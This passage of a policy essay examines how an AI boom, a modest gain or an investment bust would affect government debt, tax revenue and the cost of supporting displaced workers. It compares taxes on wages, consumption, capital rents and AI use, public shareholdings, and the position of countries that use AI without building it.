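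Kung and colleagues accept this objection and say reasonable people can disagree about the odds. They also note that politicians face strong pressure to cut taxes after a windfall and almost none to raise them after a disappointment. This undermines their argument about uncertainty, because bondholders would get only part of the gain from fast growth but bear the full loss from slow growth. By their figures of 108% and 87%, uncertainty would lower the value of the debt if Congress gave away more than about a fifth of the gain.

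## What governments could afford under different growth paths

If Congress spends an AI windfall on tax cuts, it will have less left for people who lose their jobs to AI. Most of a government's fiscal capacity, the amount it can safely spend or borrow, comes from taxes. The rest comes from lenders and shrinks when they ask for higher interest.

### Room to borrow

The earlier formula for the debt ratio also gives the largest primary deficit that a government can run every year without raising the ratio:

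steady primary deficit = debt ratio × (g − r) / (1 + g)

With debt at 100% of GDP, nominal growth of 4% and an average interest rate of 3.4%, which is close to the US position, a government can run a primary deficit of 0.6% of GDP without raising its debt ratio. The actual US primary deficit is about 2.5%. If the government had to refinance all its debt at 5%, roughly today's ten-year yield, it would need a primary surplus of 1% of GDP to keep the ratio stable. Lenders have tolerated a rising ratio for years, so the formula gives a benchmark, not a hard limit. Still, the United States would begin any of the four growth paths with little fiscal room, and AI would have to create more by raising growth more than the interest rate or tax receipts more than spending.

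### Taxes when machines do more of the work

Most rich countries tax wages more heavily than profits. Suppose a government takes 25% of wages and 15% of income from capital, and wages are 60% of GDP. If GDP is 100, revenue is 21. Now suppose AI doubles GDP to 200 while wages fall to 30% of GDP. Revenue drops to 18% of GDP, but it rises from 21 to 36, an increase of 71%.

If government spending stays the same in real terms, the government has 15 to spare. If pensions, teachers' pay and all other spending keep pace with GDP, it is 6 short. Total wages are still 60 even though the economy has doubled, so workers as a group have gained nothing from the growth and would probably want some of the 15.

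At these tax rates, revenue equals 15% of GDP plus a tenth of the labour share, so each percentage-point fall in the labour share lowers revenue by 0.1% of GDP. If the labour share falls to 30%, GDP has to grow by 17% to keep real revenue constant. If GDP grew by only 10%, real revenue would fall by 6%.

The US labour share has been falling. Employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to a December article in the International Business Times, and 2026 may be the first year since records began in 1929 in which they make up less than half. This measure excludes self-employed people's earnings from their work, so it is lower than the 60% in the example. At the example's tax rates, a one-point fall costs the government about $32 billion a year, which is small next to a deficit of $1.9 trillion.

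The United States relies on taxes on wages more than most countries do. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, reports that individual income and payroll taxes made up 84% of federal revenue in 2024. Labour's share is smaller, because the individual income tax also covers dividends and capital gains. *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026), also published by RAND, puts it at about two thirds. In the United Kingdom, income tax and national insurance raise 42% of tax revenue, according to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*.

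The tax revenue governments lose to AI depends on which jobs disappear as well as how many. Wenger estimates that AI could displace 10% to 15% of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years, with lawyers, analysts, software developers and finance professionals hit hardest. Under an income tax of 10% on the first $50,000 and 20% on anything above it, someone earning $300,000 pays $55,000 and someone earning $50,000 pays $5,000. The government therefore loses as much revenue from one $300,000 job disappearing as from eleven $50,000 jobs, although the higher salary is only six times the lower one.

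The revenue that replaces those taxes depends on how companies price AI. If a few firms own it and charge monopoly prices, most of the lost wages turn into profits. Price and Suresh calculate that the corporate tax rate would then have to roughly double to match the rate on labour. US companies' pre-tax earnings have already risen by $1.2 trillion, or 30%, in the past year, according to Hindustan Times' *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world’s fiscal crunch* (2026). Even if that whole increase were taxed at the full 21% rate, it would raise only about $250 billion.

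If competition instead drives the price of AI down to its running cost, the gain reaches consumers as lower prices, and the United States has no national sales tax to collect a share of it. Falling prices would also increase the real burden of existing debt. If real output stayed the same and prices fell by 10%, nominal GDP would fall by 10%, and a debt ratio of 100% would become 111%.

#### Public services in Europe

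European governments have a further problem because they pay for more services out of taxes. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which machines take over some tasks in private companies and in public services such as schools and hospitals. In its main case, machines take over an extra 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services, and automating each task at first cuts its cost by 20%.

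In the model, EU output rises by 12%, but the primary deficit still widens by nearly 1% of the economy's value added if governments expand public services as people's demand for them grows. Automation raises wages, which makes labour-intensive services such as hospitals and schools more expensive compared with other things, but this adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the deficit. Nearly all of the increase comes from income moving from wages to capital, which European governments tax more lightly, while public spending keeps its share of the economy.

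If governments instead hold services constant in real terms, the deficit shrinks by 1.5 points. They could let services grow by 7.3% without widening the deficit, but households would want 11.3%. Dynan and colleagues similarly found that most of the projected gain from growth in the United States comes from letting spending lag behind GDP.

### The price of replacing half of lost wages

US unemployment insurance generally pays about half of a laid-off worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. Suppose the government removed the cap and the time limit, so that everyone who lost work to AI or to the end of an AI boom received half of what they would have earned otherwise.

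The cost depends on how many people lose their jobs, which nobody knows. The table assumes that 2% do under modest gains, as in one of Dynan and colleagues' scenarios, and 15% under fast growth, the top of Wenger's range. It assumes that 5% do in the bust, about as much as US unemployment rose after 2007, and that everyone does under explosive growth. Amounts are for ten years from now, with today's GDP set to 100 and the same tax rates of 25% and 15%. In the bust, GDP is 5% below its normal path.

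| Path | Workers displaced | Labour share | Cost of the programme | Cost as a share of GDP | Revenue compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment bust | 5% | 60% | 1.8 | 1.6% | −1.3 |
| Modest gains | 2% | 59% | 0.7 | 0.5% to 0.6% | +0.1 to +2.5 |
| Fast growth | 15% | 45% | 5.5 | 1.9% to 3.4% | +6 to +30 |
| Explosive growth | 100% | 0% | 37 | 2.7% | +181 |

With growth of 5% a year, the programme uses almost all of the extra revenue. With growth at the bottom of the modest range, the extra revenue covers about a seventh of its cost.

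The programme looks cheap in the explosive case because the old wages are tiny compared with the new economy. Someone who now earns $50,000 would get about $30,000 a year in a country with nearly 14 times today's output. Few people would accept that for long. If the government instead replaced half of labour's old 60% share of GDP, the programme would cost 30% of GDP, twice what a 15% tax on capital income would raise.

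A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount whether or not they work. Dynan and colleagues estimate that paying each person $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest. That is about 16% of GDP today. If the payment rose only with inflation, after ten years it would cost about 10% of GDP with 5% annual growth, and a little over 1% with 30% annual growth.

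### Support before revenue

The ten-year figures don't show what happens in the years in between. If growth jumps to 30% and all workers lose their jobs over the first three years, a third of them each year, the half-wage programme at first costs far more than the new revenue can cover.

| Year | GDP | Cost of the programme | Extra revenue | Gap as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 10 | 2 | 6% |
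| 2 | 169 | 21 | 6 | 9% |
| 3 | 220 | 32 | 11 | 10% |
| 4 | 286 | 32 | 20 | 4% |
| 5 | 371 | 33 | 33 | 0% |
| 10 | 1,379 | 37 | 181 | none (surplus of 10%) |

The government has to borrow about 57% of today's GDP over five years. Even at an interest rate of 31%, the extra debt would be about 30% of year-five GDP, and later surpluses would soon pay it off. An explosive boom could therefore pay for its own safety net, provided lenders had confidence in the boom during the three or four worst years and the government could tax the owners of the machines.

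Slower growth makes the shortfall last longer. If 15% of workers lose their jobs over the first three years and growth is 5%, the programme's cost exceeds the extra revenue for nine years. Before interest, the total shortfall is over a fifth of today's GDP.

Borrowing against future growth also costs more if lenders expect that growth. Suppose a government borrows 1% of GDP today to help displaced workers and repays the loan with interest in ten years, when the economy has doubled. If lenders expected ordinary growth of 2% and charged a real rate of 3%, the repayment is 0.67% of GDP at that time. If they foresaw the doubling, the Ramsey rule with σ at 1 gives a rate of about 8%, and the repayment is 1.1% of GDP, the same share as with no AI boom. If interest rates rise by about half as much as growth, as in past surveys of forecasters, the repayment is about 0.86%.

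If lenders foresee the growth, it therefore helps the budget mainly through taxes, which come late, and new kinds of taxes come even later. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, points out that the welfare state, the modern income tax and the value added tax were each a response to a major economic change, and that some came late.

### The four paths compared

Income support would be the largest demand on most budgets, but governments would face others, including retraining. As a share of GDP, the United States spends less than a fifth as much on training and employment services as the average advanced economy, according to OECD figures that Dynan and colleagues cite. The evidence on retraining programmes is mixed. The better ones screen applicants, teach skills for industries that are hiring nearby, and help with practical obstacles to work.

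Electricity is another expense. Georgieva (2026), the head of the International Monetary Fund, writes in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* that data centres will use 3% of the world's electricity by 2030, more than Japan uses today. She also wants governments to build up their cyber defences quickly and, in some countries, to fund AI research. Companies pay for most computing infrastructure themselves, but governments often offer subsidies or guarantees. Guarantees cost nothing during a boom but become expensive in a bust. Bodies that test and oversee AI systems are cheap by comparison, since even $10 billion a year would be 0.03% of US GDP.

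| Path | Real interest rates | Tax base | Main calls on the budget | Room to borrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment bust | Higher during the boom, then lower unless lenders fear the debt | Wages, profits and capital gains all fall | Jobless benefits, failed guarantees, perhaps rescues | Shrinks just as the deficit grows |
| Modest gains | Up by less than about 1 point | Slightly larger | Retraining, longer jobless benefits, electricity grids | About the same as now |
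| Fast growth | Up by 1.5 to 9 points, or little change if bond buyers fear for their incomes | Larger, with more profits and fewer wages | Income support for millions of people, retraining, public services that keep up with private incomes | Small at first, larger after five to ten years |
| Explosive growth | Up by 15 to 28 points, or little change if bond buyers fear for their incomes | Wages almost disappear and capital income multiplies | Income for almost everyone, oversight of powerful AI systems | Very large within about five years if the government can tax capital |

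The fast path may be the hardest to plan for, because it displaces enough people to require a large programme, but at 5% growth it takes almost a decade to pay for one.

### When the growth never comes

The bust would cost less per year than the worst years of an explosive boom, but no later surplus would pay for it. Companies would stop building data centres, share prices would fall, and workers in construction, chipmaking and technology would lose their jobs. If GDP ends up 5% below its normal path, a debt ratio of 100% becomes 105% without any new borrowing. Lost tax revenue and half-wage payments add about 2.7 points a year. After four years, the ratio would be about 116%, plus whatever the ordinary deficit had added.

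Lower interest rates would normally offset part of the extra deficit. About a third of US debt matures within a year, so a fall of two percentage points in short-term rates would save the government roughly 0.7% of GDP a year, a quarter of the extra deficit. But the Federal Reserve could make that cut only if inflation were low enough. Inflation is above target now, partly because of the data centre boom, and a collapse in construction would help bring it down. Lenders would also have to remain confident in US debt.

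In a boom, Congress can use temporary capital gains revenue to justify tax cuts or higher benefits that are hard to reverse. Companies can deduct their losses from later profits, so corporate tax receipts would probably recover slowly after a bust. Some workers who lost their jobs to AI might not get them back, because companies can keep using cheap AI models after the firms that built the data centres have failed.

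Rugaber reports that Fed staff have begun to work through several AI scenarios. Georgieva notes that the largest cloud companies' share of highly rated bond issues has risen from under 1% to 10% in two years. These companies also invest in AI labs that then buy computing capacity from them, so one disappointment could spread quickly.

### Other things to tax

Raising taxes on wages works for a while. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood calculated the most that any labour tax could raise, allowing for people working less as the rate goes up. With s for the labour share and ε (epsilon) for how strongly people's hours respond to after-tax pay, the formula in Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, is:

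maximum labour-tax revenue, as a share of GDP = s / (1 + εs)

If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of GDP when the labour share is 60%, 26% when it is 30%, and under 10% when it is 10%. The government in the earlier example collects 15% of GDP from wages. With a labour share of 30%, it could in theory still collect that much by doubling the tax rate to about 50% or slightly more, but no rate would raise enough if the labour share fell below about 16%.

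#### Consumption

Korinek and Lockwood prefer taxes on consumption. A consumption tax at a constant rate has the same effect as a wage tax combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth, because both wages and wealth buy less. It does not discourage saving, since it takes the same share whether people spend now or later. Consumption is about two thirds of US income, so a tax of about 4.5% would replace the 3% of GDP that the government loses in the example. Collecting all US federal, state and local tax revenue this way would require a rate of 37.5%.

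Poorer people spend a larger share of their income, so a consumption tax needs to come with a payment to everyone, or an exemption for basic spending, to avoid making them worse off. An unexpected increase also takes money from retired people who already paid income tax on what they saved. High rates encourage people to evade the tax or do more for themselves at home.

If the owners of AI companies reinvest almost all their profits for ten years, a consumption tax will collect little from them during that time, but displaced workers will need help immediately.

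#### Capital and unusual profits

Taxing capital raises money sooner than taxing consumption. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, argue that it is also the only lasting remedy for inequality. In their model, once AI can do all essential work, computers and robots are the scarcest input, and nearly all income goes to their owners. They therefore favour giving people a stake in this capital, or paying a basic income out of taxes on it. They mostly agree with Korinek and Lockwood about who would have the money, but disagree about whether to tax it when owners earn it or when they spend it.

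The usual objection to taxing capital is that it reduces investment. Lawder (2026), in *IMF research shows better tax system design can raise revenue*, reports an IMF finding that ordinary corporate taxes raise the cost of capital by 15% to 20%. The IMF's alternative is to let companies deduct investment immediately and to tax rents, the profits above what was needed to attract the investment.

Suppose a company spends $100 on servers, the interest rate is 5% and the tax rate is 25%. Deducting the full cost immediately saves the company $25 in tax today. If the servers earn $105 next year, the tax on that is $26.25, which is worth $25 today, so the company pays no net tax and the tax gives it no reason to cancel the project. If the servers earn $150, the tax is worth $35.71 today, and the government keeps about $10.70 after the deduction, a quarter of the profit above the 5% return.

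The IMF estimates that such a system would raise the long-run capital stock by 6.4% in advanced economies and 8.2% in low-income ones. But the government gives up revenue while companies are building and gets it back only if the projects succeed, so in a bust it would have paid a quarter of the cost of the empty data centres. It would also have to pay companies for their losses to treat them fairly, which is politically awkward. And it cannot easily distinguish monopoly profits from the returns on a risky investment that succeeded.

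More conventional options include raising the corporate and top income tax rates and ending the rule that exempts an inherited asset's past gains from tax. These changes need no new institutions, but companies can move profits abroad if other countries do not raise their corporate rates too.

#### AI companies, chips and tokens

Proposed taxes on AI include a token tax on the text or images a model produces, a compute tax on the chips that run it, and a robot tax on machines. Korinek and Lockwood judge them by who pays. A tax on what households buy from AI services works like a sales tax, and governments could add it to an existing one. A tax on the chips or robots a business uses discourages investment, so they would reserve it for a more distant future in which autonomous AI systems own much of the economy and spend little on anything people consume. In a simple version of that case, the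 best yearly tax on the systems' capital equals people's rate of impatience, often put at about 4%.

One reason to tax business use of AI earlier is to slow the displacement of workers, though this also delays productivity gains. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once office workers start thinking about switching to manual jobs. Defining what to tax is another obstacle. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reviews earlier doubts about whether anyone can define or administer a tax on robots and automation. A bank that uses a model to check loan applications, for example, has no robot count to declare. The IMF has proposed no special AI tax but wants countries to adapt their tax systems, according to Mann's *IMF Wants Tax Systems Ready for AI Age* (2026).

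#### Owning a share

A government could also own part of the AI companies. It might buy shares through a public investment fund, give each citizen an account that holds shares, or require the companies to pay a one-time tax in stock. Companies could also promise in advance to share exceptional profits, which is known as a windfall clause. OpenAI has proposed AI taxes and investment returns that go directly to citizens, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets*, though one critic called its document a "policymercial".

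Shares are good insurance for a government against automation, because they pay most when AI succeeds and wage taxes are shrinking. They also give the government part of the income that companies would otherwise shield from tax, since firms avoid tax in order to pay their shareholders more. Dynan and colleagues point out that much of the value builds up before a company sells shares to the public, that politicians may steer the fund towards favoured firms, and that officials would have to define an AI company. If the government borrows to buy the shares, it is betting that they will earn more than the interest on its debt. In the bust, it would lose that bet in the same year that its tax revenue fell and its spending on the unemployed rose. Building up a fund slowly from taxes is safer, but the fund will not have much to pay out if automation comes soon.

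### Countries that use AI but do not build it

A country that hosts no AI companies can lose wage taxes without gaining taxes on the profits. In the example where the labour share falls from 60% to 30%, revenue falls to 13.5% of GDP instead of 18% if foreigners own all the new capital and pay no tax in the country. If GDP also grows by only 20% instead of doubling, real revenue falls by 23%.

Bastani and colleagues found the same pattern in their European model. If foreign investors provide the extra capital, the deficit widens even when the government holds public services constant, because income that leaves the country escapes consumption tax and possibly capital tax. Growiec and colleagues note that gains going to foreigners affect the distribution of income within a country in the same way as gains going to autonomous AI systems.

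At the end of 2025, the IMF ran a closed exercise in Washington with about 50 experts, including people from Google DeepMind, RAND and the Federal Reserve Board. InternetUA's *МВФ назвав несподівану загрозу штучного інтелекту для економіки* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, says the participants worried most about losing income tax from office workers. The IMF warned that countries that mainly use AI without developing it are most at risk, which covers most of the world outside the United States and China. Fewer countries may be at risk than that, since Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, also counts the Asian countries that supply AI hardware among those gaining from the boom now.

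These countries would pay higher interest rates too. Investors can move money between countries, so yields tend to rise elsewhere if American companies borrow heavily or American growth speeds up. For a country with debt of 60% of GDP and unchanged growth, a two-point rise in rates eventually adds 1.2% of GDP to its annual interest bill, with no extra growth to cover it. The United States could make this worse by how it spends its windfall. The IMF finds that debt-financed tax cuts raise interest rates worldwide and crowd out investment abroad, according to Anadolu Agency's *IMF warns debt-financed tax cuts increase global interest rates*.

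Governments that cannot borrow in their own currency are the most exposed. Suppose all of a country's debt is in dollars. If its currency falls by 20% as investors move their money to the United States, its debt ratio rises from 60% to 75%. A central bank that issues the currency its government borrows in can buy the government's bonds in a panic, as the Bank of England did in 2022, but this country's central bank can spend only the dollars it has saved. Euro area members are in between, because the European Central Bank decides whether to buy their bonds. They include Greece and Slovakia, where Bastani and colleagues estimate that automation would widen the deficit by more than three times as much as in Luxembourg or the Netherlands.

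Poorer countries may also wait longer for the benefits. Georgieva writes that advanced economies are three times better equipped with digital infrastructure than low-income ones. A country that exports call-centre work or basic programming could lose jobs and foreign currency earnings before its own companies make much use of AI.

Consumption taxes suit these countries better than taxes on profits, because the country where the customer lives collects them. If Kenyan customers buy a service from an American AI company, Kenya can charge its sales tax on the purchase even if the company reports no profit there. Governments can also buy shares in foreign AI companies, which would pay off in the same years that automation cut their tax revenue. Norway could do this easily with its oil fund, but a government that already borrows in dollars at high rates would add to its risks.
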